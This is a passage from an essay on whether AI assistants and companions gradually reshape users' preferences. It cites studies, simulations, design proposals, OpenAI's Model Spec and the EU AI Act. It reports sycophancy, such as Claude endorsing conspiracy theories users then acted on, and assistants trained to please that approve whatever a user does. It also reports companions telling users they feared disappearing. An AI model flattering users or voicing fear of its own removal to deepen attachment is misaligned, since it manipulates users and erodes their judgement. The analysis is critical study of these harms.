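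Several interviewees also understood that their companions mirrored them. One said the companion wasn't human and didn't love them back, and that this was no problem. When software updates changed the companions' personalities, many users worked hard to restore them, some by moving the companion to another company's model. If they had secretly wanted to leave, an update that spoiled the companion would have been a convenient time to do so.

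But the researchers found these people through companion communities and TikTok, where people who regretted such a relationship would be harder to find. Some companions had also said they were afraid of disappearing, which often strengthened the bond. People may therefore have tried to restore their companions partly because of the influence they were supposed to be judging. Still, the interviews show that people can know an AI system has changed them greatly and not be horrified.

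### What regret and contentment can tell us

Regret can depend on how someone describes the history. Cheng and colleagues showed their donors charts that labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud to find themselves mostly in the first category, though it also included requests as harmless as asking for a text to say you can't make it to dinner. The researchers tried to be fair, and their survey never suggested possible harms, but the same data labelled "quick answers" and "long discussions" might have worried fewer people.

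In another of their experiments, a change of wording had a small effect, but enough to change which kind of answer people chose more often. They asked 198 people to choose between pairs of answers to personal questions, where one answer in each pair left more of the thinking to the user. People chose that answer 46% of the time when asked simply which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked to suppose that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves.

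Christman could set aside a reaction to a loaded description, because such a description isn't an adequate account of the history. It is less clear what a neutral description would be. Ana might be appalled to hear that the developers rewarded the assistant for pleasing people, but untroubled to hear that it learned which replies people found helpful. Both descriptions could be true of the same training.

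Users' contentment is also hard to interpret, because the shaping may have produced it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, such as conspiracy theories, and had acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In the rated sample, such conversations got more thumbs-up ratings than average. The users' satisfaction was not evidence that the influence was harmless, because the influence had removed their reason to complain.

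One could say the same of Ana, but the argument is dangerous if we use it freely. If we treat her regret as proof that the influence was bad, and her contentment as proof only of how deep it went, nothing she says can count in the assistant's favour. We can check the facts behind a conspiracy theory without relying on the believer, but we have no similar check for a preference for quiet evenings. We therefore need some other reason to distrust her contentment, such as evidence that it disappears when she spends a few weeks away from the assistant.

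Neither study can show a slow drift in what people want. Sharma and colleagues looked only at single conversations. Some of the donated histories cover years, but they record how people asked for help, not what they came to want. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) adds that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests following up with people after they receive guidance.

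### A study that could test it

A better study would begin before the influence starts. Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who are about to start using an assistant for personal matters, and randomly give them either an ordinary one or one that regularly offers objections and alternatives. They could pay a third group to keep to practical uses. On the first day, everyone would rate how much they cared about their friends, work and hobbies, and say which causes of change they would accept. They would answer the same questions three years later. Only some would also answer every six months, because repeated questions might remind people where they started and slow the drift.

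At the end, the researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. Three would get an account of what had changed and how the assistant had behaved, including how its developers had trained it, worded in a plain, friendly or critical way. The fourth would get no account. Everyone would then rate how they felt about the person they had become, on a scale like Quante's, from wholehearted endorsement to deep rejection. The researchers would separately ask whether they wanted to use the assistant less.

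Suppose 10% of those who got no account rejected the change in themselves. If about 30% rejected it after each of the three accounts, learning the history would seem to matter, whatever the wording. If 12% rejected it after the friendly account and 50% after the critical one, most of the effect would come from the wording.

To find out whether people's contentment depends on the assistant, researchers would have a random half of the participants go without it for a month and then answer again. If many more people in that half than in the other now rejected the change, their earlier approval probably depended on using the assistant. The researchers would have to allow for annoyance at losing it. They should also check a year later whether those who rejected the change had tried to reverse it, since people can easily say they will cut back without doing so.

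Parts of this are already practical. Cheng and colleagues' tool lets people share labels for their messages without sharing the conversations. Companies hold far more data, but Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before following the same users over time.

Keeping people in the study would be harder. Zhang and colleagues lost most of their participants in about a year, and the people who left this study might be the ones with the most regrets. The researchers would therefore need to stay in touch with those who gave up the assistant. The assistants would also change during the three years, so the researchers would have to record how each version behaved.

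Some participants would probably accept their history however it was described, and still accept it after a month away, even though they had said on the first day that they would never want to change for that reason. The researchers could show them that first statement and ask how they now viewed it. If they stood by the change, the study would show that their earlier and later selves disagreed, but not which was right.

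## Is being shaped by an AI system different from being shaped by family, friends and culture?

Ana could accept a full explanation of how she changed and still ask why it matters that a chatbot was involved. Her parents taught her to value loyalty, a teacher got her painting, and her friends talked her into half the films she loves, yet nobody tells her those preferences aren't her own.

Economists once had a similar argument about advertising. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Galbraith thought that wants can't be urgent if the production that satisfies them also created them. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that this doesn't follow. He argued that people left to themselves would want hardly any of the comforts of civilisation, but that this doesn't make those comforts unimportant.

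Hayek seems right that a want can come from outside and still matter. But some outside sources may be worse than others, as most people believe sects are. To answer Ana, we have to compare the assistant with the people who might otherwise have influenced her.

### What other people contribute

Relational theories of autonomy hold that other people help make self-government possible and don't merely threaten it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds. On causal theories, relationships strengthen or damage the abilities a person needs to be autonomous, such as thinking critically about their own motives. On constitutive theories, the right relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so someone could have all these abilities and still lack autonomy.

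Relationships affect people's trust in themselves. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod describes a woman who grieves after an early miscarriage while others call it "a blessing in disguise". Partly because nobody takes her grief seriously, she comes to feel incapable of putting it into words. In an example from Paul Benson, a doctor treats his excitable wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him and loses her sense of her own worth, although she can reason as well as ever. On these accounts, a good relationship takes people's feelings seriously and treats them as competent to run their own lives.

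An assistant can seem to do both, sometimes more reliably than a busy friend. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people used chatbots to put difficult emotions into words and to reflect on their lives, but concludes that chatbots also constrain the conditions in which people exercise autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but that the case of AI companions is more ambiguous. McLeod's theory suggests this is because self-trust must be justified, and it isn't when people overestimate their competence. If the assistant approves of whatever Ana decides, she will feel surer of herself whether or not she has decided well.

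On Andrea Westlund's account, autonomy depends on whether a person is disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two women who both accept a subordinate role for religious reasons. One is prepared to respond to critics, even if they don't convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. Ana might also count as autonomous, even in History B, if she can take her sister's questions about the painting seriously. Critics object that people who have absorbed an oppressive ideology can often defend it very confidently. Ana, too, could have picked up a fluent defence of quiet evenings from the assistant.

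Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires real power over the important parts of one's life. A medieval serf lacks this power, however content they are, because the lord controls their daily affairs. Ana can close the app whenever she likes, so she still controls her evenings. But if the assistant is her only company, its provider has power over something that matters a great deal to her.

Some friends and relatives would not meet these requirements, and an assistant might meet several of them. So it makes more sense to compare particular features of the influence than to compare machines with people in general.

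### An objective behind the influence

Developers train an assistant towards some target, such as users' approval, and the company usually hopes to make money from the assistant. Advertisers also have commercial aims, but people don't simply follow advertisements. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* uses evidence about targeted advertising to argue against the common claim that people have little control over automated influence.

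Suppose a company paid a woman called Marta to ring Ana every evening, and gave her a bonus whenever Ana enjoyed the call. Marta would soon learn to approve of Ana staying in. Most people would probably feel as uneasy about this as about History B, so the unease seems to come more from the incentive than from the AI.

Marta might grow fond of Ana, though, and tell her to go out even if it cost her the bonus. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that employers never have as much control over a person as a provider has over an AI companion. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtimes, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else. A provider can replace a companion's whole manner and keep the conversation going. In February 2023, an update to the companion app Replika removed sexual role-play, and users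 described companions they had known for months or years as "cold" and "a different person".

Nobody inside the conversation can answer for such a change. Lange compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if she knew, complaining to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. Lange concludes that companies have a weighty, though not always decisive, moral reason not to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to make such changes. This concerns what companies owe their users, and a preference formed in such a relationship could still be the user's own. But the relationship lacks a safeguard that Marta provides, because her employer can't edit her conscience.

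An objective can also leave out what people care about. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a simplified formula for how a social media feed ranks posts:

score = P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − penalties

P stands for the predicted probability of each reaction, and the penalties cover likely fake accounts, poor-quality news and clickbait. If one post has a 50% chance of a like and an otherwise equal post has a 20% chance of an angry comment, the first earns 0.5 points and the second 0.6, so the post more likely to draw an angry comment ranks higher.

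Brown objects that reactions like these are poor evidence of second-order desires. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, hate it, or have paused because their spouse was talking. In an experiment Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and still had them in the final weeks without being paid to, which suggests they had been using their phones more than they wanted to.

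A friend who sees Ana watching rubbish can ask whether she really wants to. An assistant could ask too, so whether it differs from a friend in this respect depends on what its developers reward. If they reward only approval, they have much the same problem as the designers of the feed.

### One provider and millions of people

Churches, schools and broadcasters also influence millions of people. To see whether a chatbot can too, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They searched 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage of other words that had earlier followed a similar pattern.

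Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the evidence for an increase was strong for only 13 of them.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several things, the chatbot used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

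Yakura and colleagues consider this effect comparable in size to that of a conversation between two people. But a person's favourite words reach a few dozen acquaintances, while the words a company's model uses often can reach hundreds of millions of users. In a simulation, a word favoured at the centre of a network also spread to people who had no direct contact with it.

However, a change in vocabulary doesn't imply a change in values, since people can start saying "delve" and still care about the same things. The experiment covered a single session, and podcast speakers aren't typical of the population. Use of "delve" also later fell below the expected level, plausibly because people had learned to recognise it as chatbot language and newer models used it less. That kind of correction depends on people noticing the influence, and a slight bias towards quiet evenings is harder to notice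 than an unusual word.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) distinguishes planned framing of people's choices from framing that arises without a planner. Sunstein and other defenders of nudges say it is pointless to object to framing in general, because every choice is framed somehow. Koralus replies that old cities have layouts too, but many of them grew without a planner. Families and customs similarly frame people's choices without anyone directing the whole. Because people then try different things, they can learn from one another's successes and mistakes, as happens in science and markets. If a central system frames everyone's choices with the same picture of the world, people have fewer chances to discover where that picture is wrong.

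This is a good reason for a society to worry, but less reason to worry about Ana, whose preference isn't less her own because a million strangers share it. Scale would affect her more directly if her sister and friends used the same assistant, because their opinions would no longer be independent of the assistant's. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, similarly argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger against the whole arrangement than against single interactions.

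### Constant availability

A spouse may be around most of the time, and a sect can surround its members day and night. But people sleep, get busy and lose patience, and then we have to ask someone else or think for ourselves. A sect may also stop its members from talking to outsiders, whereas Ana can call anyone she likes.

The remaining difference is mostly timing, since the assistant can answer before a friend has even seen Ana's message. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, suggests that these chatbots can replace people when immediate affirmation becomes easier than tolerating disagreement or seeking human support. But the effect depends on what the assistant says. If it asked Ana what she would miss by staying in, its speed might help her think.

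### Agreement without needs

A deferential spouse is a closer human comparison to an AI system than a flattering friend. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a "Deferential Wife" who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and counts her own interests as less important than his. Philosophers usually ask whether she is autonomous, but Ana's position is more like the husband's. He lives with someone who hardly ever objects, and he may come to think that his preferences are simply reasonable.

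Even a deferential wife has interests of her own, and one day she may be too ill or too angry to defer. A flatterer usually wants something, which can expose him. By contrast, an AI companion has no needs of its own, according to *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (Leuenberger, 2026).

Leuenberger sees advantages in conversations with an AI companion that are entirely about the user. They can prompt self-reflection, much as a diary does. People can return to an embarrassing or repetitive subject without burdening a listener, and they can try out sides of themselves they have never shown anyone. But if a companion puts up with cruelty, its user may conclude that the cruelty is tolerable. Users can also get on with a companion without empathy, and Leuenberger worries that they could carry this habit into their relationships with people.

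Developers can change how agreeable a system is. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a companion called Lexa that affirmed its user's perspective but also helped her consider other people's viewpoints and encouraged her to seek human support.

An AI assistant can't so easily be given a life of its own. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, point out that, unlike a human assistant, it has no position of its own and exists only in relation to the user's position. Ana therefore never has to make room for it, as she would for a friend who needs help moving house on the night she had planned to paint. That doesn't make her preferences any less her own, just as keeping a diary, which has no needs either, wouldn't. It matters more if the assistant replaces her friends, because she may then spend weeks without anyone expecting anything of her.

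### A detailed record

A parent or a partner of thirty years may know a person better than any assistant does, and some sects collect their members' confessions. The assistant's record is unusual because it is both very complete and very narrow. It can contain every word Ana has typed to it, but as Leuenberger notes, an AI companion can't observe what users do or ask other people about them. If Ana writes that her friends bore her, the assistant has no record of the dinner where she laughed until midnight, which a friend who was there would remember.

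A record can still reveal something friends miss. Brown imagines Hao, a married man whose bisexuality has come to play little part in his life. He notices that his social media feed is full of LGBTQ+ content, thinks about why, and decides to explore that side of himself. A BBC journalist reported that she realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending LGBTQ+ content to her.

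In another of Brown's examples, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative Muslim and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. The real explanation for the posts might be that she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. When a friend recommends something, we can usually ask why and decide whether the reason applies to us, but Hao and Farah have to guess the reason.

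Records don't obviously make an influence stronger, either, since a chatbot's memory made little difference to most outcomes in the DeepMind and British experiments.

A clearer difference is who holds the information. In interviews for the Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*, long-term users of AI companions often treated their disclosures as held within the relationship, not simply as data sent to a company. But the company that stores a user's messages is outside that relationship, whereas a husband who knows his wife's secrets is part of the relationship in which she told them.

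### No outsider in the conversation

Ana's friends used to hear the advice the others gave her. If one of them had urged her every week to drop the rest, somebody would probably have objected. She doesn't have that protection with the assistant, but people also talk alone with therapists, priests and controlling partners. A therapist has colleagues and a professional body that takes complaints, while a controlling partner may work hard to keep other people away.

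Koralus thinks that personalised influence is especially hard for a community to challenge. People can argue about whether a health warning belongs on a sugary drink because they all see the same warning, but if each person gets a different message, they have no shared experience to argue about. What happened to Ana in History B could happen to thousands of others, and each of them might attribute it to getting older.

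On the other hand, a chat leaves a transcript, which most private conversations don't. Ana's chats are hidden mainly because nobody who knows her normally reads them, and she could show her sister three years of messages in an afternoon.

A sect comes closest to combining all these features, since it can have its own purpose, surround its members, learn their secrets and keep outsiders away. But sects make demands, and members may come to resent them. In History B, the assistant asks nothing of Ana, so she has little reason to pull away. In History C, the assistant may be just as available, private and well informed, and may belong to the same company, but it gives her reasons to weigh, as a good friend might.

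## What should a system do about its influence on what people want?

A friend who remembered how much Ana used to love her friends' dinners would have to decide whether to keep mentioning them, and so would an assistant with a memory. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers meant to help people live by their own values. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" by holding to the values a person started with, or "chase the horizon" by following whatever values they have now.

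Both approaches can go wrong. An assistant that holds to earlier preferences might spend years reminding Ana of dinners she has really stopped enjoying, which would be a form of value lock-in. But one that always follows the latest preferences will treat any excuse as a new value. Lang gives the example of a lapsed vegetarian who finds it hard to give up meat and so denies ever having had the ideal.

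### Asking before updating

Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to become. Its advice aims to help the user become more like the person they want to be. Suppose it suggests that Ana ring a friend, and she replies that this isn't who she is. It may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still care about her friends but deny it because keeping up with them is hard. "I never cared about that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer care" suggests a change, but she could say either as an excuse.

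Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons before the adviser revises its picture of the user. For example, Ana asks the assistant to stop suggesting that she ring people, saying she isn't sociable any more. The assistant asks what changed, and explains that in her first month she called her friends the most important thing in her life, but over the past year she has turned down most of their invitations, usually after saying she was tired. It asks how she felt the morning after she cancelled, and whether she has ever gone out tired and been glad she did.

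If Ana answers that big groups have always drained her and she would rather see one friend at a time, the assistant should correct its notes. If she says she feels she is letting herself down whenever she cancels, Lang would take this as some evidence that she still holds the old value. If she doesn't know, the assistant should leave its notes unchanged for now. She can stay home regardless of her answer, because the assistant may question her but not overrule her. She also doesn't have to prove that quiet evenings are worth wanting, only give the assistant reason to believe that her values have changed.

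Lang wants the adviser to ask for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and hard to account for, and less when it is minor. This works badly for slow change. If Ana's rating of her friends falls from 9 to 3 in six one-point steps, each step looks minor, and the assistant has little reason to ask about any. It would need to compare her current rating with its oldest record as well as its latest.

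A more serious gap is that Lang's three explanations omit the possibility that the adviser caused the change. In History B, Ana really has changed, and she may feel estranged from the woman who loved those dinners. Lang counts such estrangement as evidence of a genuine change, so the assistant would update its notes without mentioning its own part. For the conversation to help her, the assistant would also have to tell her that it had approved nearly every time she stayed in.

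### Limits on the path

*Constructive Alignment* deals with the system's influence more directly. It proposes that designers should govern how people's preferences change over time, instead of only satisfying the preferences people already have. It divides preferences into four layers:

- short-term wants, such as Ana's wish to lie on the sofa tonight
- instrumental goals, such as getting to bed early so that she is fresh for work
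- identity, such as being someone who turns up for her friends
- values, such as loyalty

A system that treats these layers as a single target will tend to serve whichever is easiest to observe, which for a chatbot is probably the first.

Like the dynamic-reward model, the proposal assumes the person can change in response to the system. But it distinguishes between her beliefs and her preferences, and between what the AI does and how its designers set up the interaction. Ana might have changed because of the assistant's replies, or because the app sends her a cheerful message every evening, and the two causes need different remedies.

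The system would try to improve the person's well-being within five limits. The examples in the last column apply them to Ana.

| Limit | What someone would measure | Question about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How strongly the layers pull in different directions over time | Do her evenings clash more and more with her loyalty to her friends? |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied the person is with the whole path at the end | Looking back, would she have wanted it to go differently? |
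| Bounded influence | How far her preferences are from where they would be under some baseline | How much less does she care about her friends than she would have without the assistant? |
| Epistemic integrity | Whether factual errors behind her preferences grow | Is she increasingly convinced, wrongly, that her friends find her tiring? |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control she keeps over her future, including what she will come to want | Could she still go back to her old evenings? |

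Reflective endorsement relies on Ana's approval at the end, which she may give only because of the shaping, while bounded influence doesn't depend on her approval. Suppose she would have kept rating her friends at 9 without the assistant, but with it her rating falls by one point every six months. The gaps between the two ratings at the six half-yearly checks are then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 21. If the designers had set a limit of 10 on this total, the assistant would have reached it at the fourth check.

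The paper also sets a cap at each check, which it describes as a limit on the speed of change. But the formula as written compares Ana with the baseline, not with herself six months earlier, so it limits her total distance from the baseline. This handles slow change better than a true speed limit would, because a limit of one point every six months would allow all six steps.

If a tutor gives someone a lasting love of music, the gap never closes, so the running total keeps using up the budget for as long as anyone counts. The budget also doesn't account for why a person changed. If Ana ends up the same in Histories B and C, by equal steps, both add 21 to the total, even though she weighed arguments in one and was flattered in the other.

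How much of a change to attribute to the assistant depends on the baseline. If Ana's friends had moved away and her rating would have fallen to 5 even without an assistant, the assistant would account for only two of the six points. *Constructive Alignment* suggests using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It also warns that a no-intervention baseline fails people whose existing path involves addiction or discrimination, since they may need an intervention to regain control.

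The proposal does not specify who should choose the baseline or set the budgets. It treats these as modelling decisions that involve moral commitments, and leaves them open. A company that earns more when people chat more has a reason to choose a large budget, while a cautious regulator could choose one so small that it rules out History C. Ana could set her own limits on her first day, but she would hardly know what a budget of 10 meant. She could more easily say which causes of change she would accept, but the formula has no term for that.

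### A simulation of anchored users

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate what happens when everyone has an assistant that pulls them towards their past values. Each simulated person has values V, and their assistant has a model M of those values. The person's surroundings have an ideal set of values E, which moves over time. Leaving out the influence of other people and some random variation, the model is:

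change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of them. The anchoring parameter α is how strongly the assistant pulls them towards that picture, which is always somewhat out of date. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures influence on the user, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

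People in the model do better the closer they are to E, both directly and through the tasks they delegate to the assistant. With 1,000 people and slowly moving norms, a higher α lowered utility. Strongly anchored people also took longer to recover from a sudden change in norms. In one run with an extreme change, people with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms but still used their assistants heavily, because the assistants' outdated picture still matched them.

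The cost of anchoring can be worked out by hand if E moves at a steady speed. The assistant's picture then trails the person by 1/λ steps, so it pulls them back with a force of α/λ. To keep pace with E anyway, they have to be far enough behind it for learning to make up the difference:

w × lag = 1 + α/λ

With the paper's usual values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, this gives the following lags:

| Anchoring strength α | Steps behind the ideal values |
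|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 120 |

If the assistant updates five times as fast, the last figure falls from 120 to 40. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, when drift is steady, the total error rises with α, so any fixed level of anchoring adds error.

Most of this follows from the assumptions. E is by definition the best thing to value, people move towards it when they learn, and the assistant can only pull them back, so anchoring could not help. The model is more useful for showing how the harm depends on updating speed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society can also move in a harmful direction, for example by eroding human rights, and that old values might then protect people. If everyone around Ana gave up their friends for chatbots and this became the new ideal in the model, she would be classed as badly adapted for still wanting dinners.

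Unlike the assistant in History B, the assistant in this model also never moves anyone's preferences somewhere new. Fast updating would not help in History B, because the assistant's picture of Ana would follow her down from 9 to 3 and soon contain almost no trace of the 9. So the simulation supports chasing the horizon only if people's values mostly change for the better, and for reasons other than the assistant.

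One extension of the model adds sycophancy, which hides from users how badly the assistant's picture of them fits. Without sycophancy, people in the model become less likely to use an assistant as the mismatch grows. With a mismatch of 0.5 and the paper's usual settings, the chance of use is about 29%, but it rises to about 88% if sycophancy hides 90% of the mismatch's effect. In another extension, society's norms partly follow what people currently value, so anchoring individuals also slows changes in the norms.

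Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the anchor whenever a person is far from E. In practice, an assistant would have to guess what E is, and they accept that it would need a stand-in for E. In Ana's case, the assistant would have to decide how much her friends ought to matter to her.

### Measures a developer could try

Less ambitious measures don't require a theory of ideal values. They do different jobs:

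| Measure | Could it reveal a slow change? | Could it show the cause? | Could it slow the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of the user's own views | Yes, if she reads it | Only if it covers the assistant's replies too | Only if she acts on it |
| Periodic neutral questions | Yes | Not without a comparison group | Perhaps, by making her think |
| Pointing to other people | Indirectly, because they may notice | Sometimes | Probably, if she contacts them |
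| Ratings months later | Mostly changes she regrets | Rarely | Yes, if developers train on them |
| Penalties on induced change | Yes, if someone can measure preferences | Roughly | Yes |

A history of Ana's views would work best if it also counted the assistant's replies. If she could see that the assistant had approved of 290 of the 300 evenings she spent at home, she would have some evidence against her belief that she simply grew out of her friends. The number alone wouldn't settle the matter, because she may have needed most of those evenings.

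Periodic questions are hard to keep neutral. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people favoured a treatment described by its survival rate over one described by its death rate, although the odds were identical. Ana would probably answer "Are you still enjoying your quiet evenings?" differently from "Do you miss your friends?" Asking her to rate the importance of her friends from 0 to 10, in the same words each time, is better, but even that might prompt her to ring one of them, which would distort the measurement even though she might be glad she called.

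An assistant can suggest that Ana talk to other people without knowing what she really values. Lang expects good advisers to send users out into the world, since a man who wants to be a more attentive father is unlikely to become one by talking to a chatbot. If Ana expects people to be more judgemental than they are, as participants in the experiment by Shi and colleagues did, ringing someone could correct that belief without the assistant arguing against anything she wants. The suggestion helps less in History A, where her friends have gone, and a company that profits from long conversations may not want its assistant to make it.

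Ratings collected months later could identify advice that felt good at the time but turned out badly, such as messages that Claude wrote and people later regretted sending. They are much less effective against a change the person comes to like, because training on them would reward the assistant for causing it. It is also difficult to tell which of several hundred replies led to a good or bad outcome. Collecting the ratings after a few weeks without the assistant might help with the first problem, but it would not help identify which replies were responsible.

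In 2022, Carroll and other researchers proposed penalizing recommender systems for changing users' preferences. The developer predicts how a new system would shift people's preferences, compares that with how they would shift without it, and trains the system to keep the difference small. An assistant's developer could estimate the difference by giving some users a plainer version. But an average can hide changes in individual users. If the ordinary assistant made half its users two points more keen on their friends and the other half two points less keen, the average change would be zero. Like the influence budget, a penalty would count against History C unless it made an exception for arguments.

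For an existing product, the cheapest useful approach is probably to record users' preferences on their first day, ask them the same few questions every six months, and track a comparison group. The company could then at least tell whether it had a problem. Penalties require all of this, plus a judgment about which changes are bad.

### Two rules and slow change

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, models need to understand people's values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Human agency is one of the new version's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose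 and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes close to Ana's case. It criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval" and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. It says a model should instead consider how the user might respond to more information or more thought, and raise those points when appropriate, without treating its guess about what they would decide as their decision. This rules out both the flattering assistant in History B and one that secretly tries to get Ana out of the house.

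The passage's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. That is a single decision with an obvious moment to speak up, but in Ana's case there is no such moment on any particular evening. The passage also mentions a person's "deeper commitments", but by the third year Ana's may have changed too. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

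Other parts of the Spec could make slow change harder to notice. According to Mowshowitz, models should use what they remember about a user silently or naturally where possible. That is fine for recommending a restaurant, but co-reasoning requires telling the user what the record contains. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. Ana would probably choose a warm style, and warm versions increased people's wish for AI companionship in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

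Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults. Users can override many of the Spec's defaults, so Ana could probably tell the assistant to stop raising objections. This respects her wishes, but it also means that a preference the assistant helped to produce can lead her to remove the check on that preference. Models also don't always follow the Spec. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

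Unlike the Spec, the European Union's AI Act has legal force. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

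The ban can cover harm that builds up slowly. Recital 29, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act, includes harms "accumulated over time", whether or not the provider intended them. A companion app that used hidden techniques to cut a user off from other people, until he became seriously depressed, could break the law even if no single conversation did much damage.

History B is a much weaker case. The assistant praised Ana openly, and it is debatable whether a habit that emerged from training counts as "purposefully manipulative". A court would also look for a decision that Ana would not otherwise have made, and she made hundreds of small ones, each of them reasonable. Even if it found one, she is content, and the Act covers harms such as damage to health or finances. A change in what she wants isn't by itself a harm of that kind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* made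 a similar objection to the draft, and the final text still applies only if behaviour is distorted. So the Act covers some slow harms but probably not slow preference change by itself.

### Guarding preferences also shapes them

One objection to all these safeguards is that they influence people too. An assistant that asks Ana whether she misses her friends may make her miss them. Lang calls this the interference problem, and notes that people tend to give machines too much authority, possibly even on questions about themselves. If the assistant tells Ana that she is a sociable person at heart, she may believe it, start accepting invitations and become sociable, even if she wasn't before.

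Lang replies that an adviser with no influence would be useless, so we should ask how it influences people. The risk is greater when someone consults the adviser constantly, trusts it automatically or has few other people to talk to, and when the adviser plays on emotions or biases. Lang would let users decide how much influence they want, and would otherwise have the adviser keep to factual statements in neutral wording. That seems a reasonable default. But Ana talks to the assistant every day and sees few people, so she is among those most at risk. By the third year the assistant may have influenced how much influence she wants it to have, so she would do better to decide on the first day.

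Lang also thinks many separate personal assistants are less dangerous than one central system, but this is less reassuring if a few companies train most of them. In a further extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, values the developer chose made communities more alike even when people had little influence on each other.

We can check whether a safeguard protects Ana's judgement or promotes a particular way of life by asking whether the assistant would have questioned her just as much if her rating had risen from 3 to 9. If it questions only shifts away from friends, it is promoting friendship. Its developers may have good reason to do this, such as knowing that its replies lean away from friendship, but they should tell users they are doing it.

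Even-handed questioning isn't neutral either, since it makes every change slightly harder and so favours whatever a person valued first. But leaving out the safeguards wouldn't make the assistant neutral, because it influenced Ana in History B without them. If Ana knows why the assistant is asking about her friends, and can say no without it asking again the next evening, its question influences her in much the same way as a friend's would.
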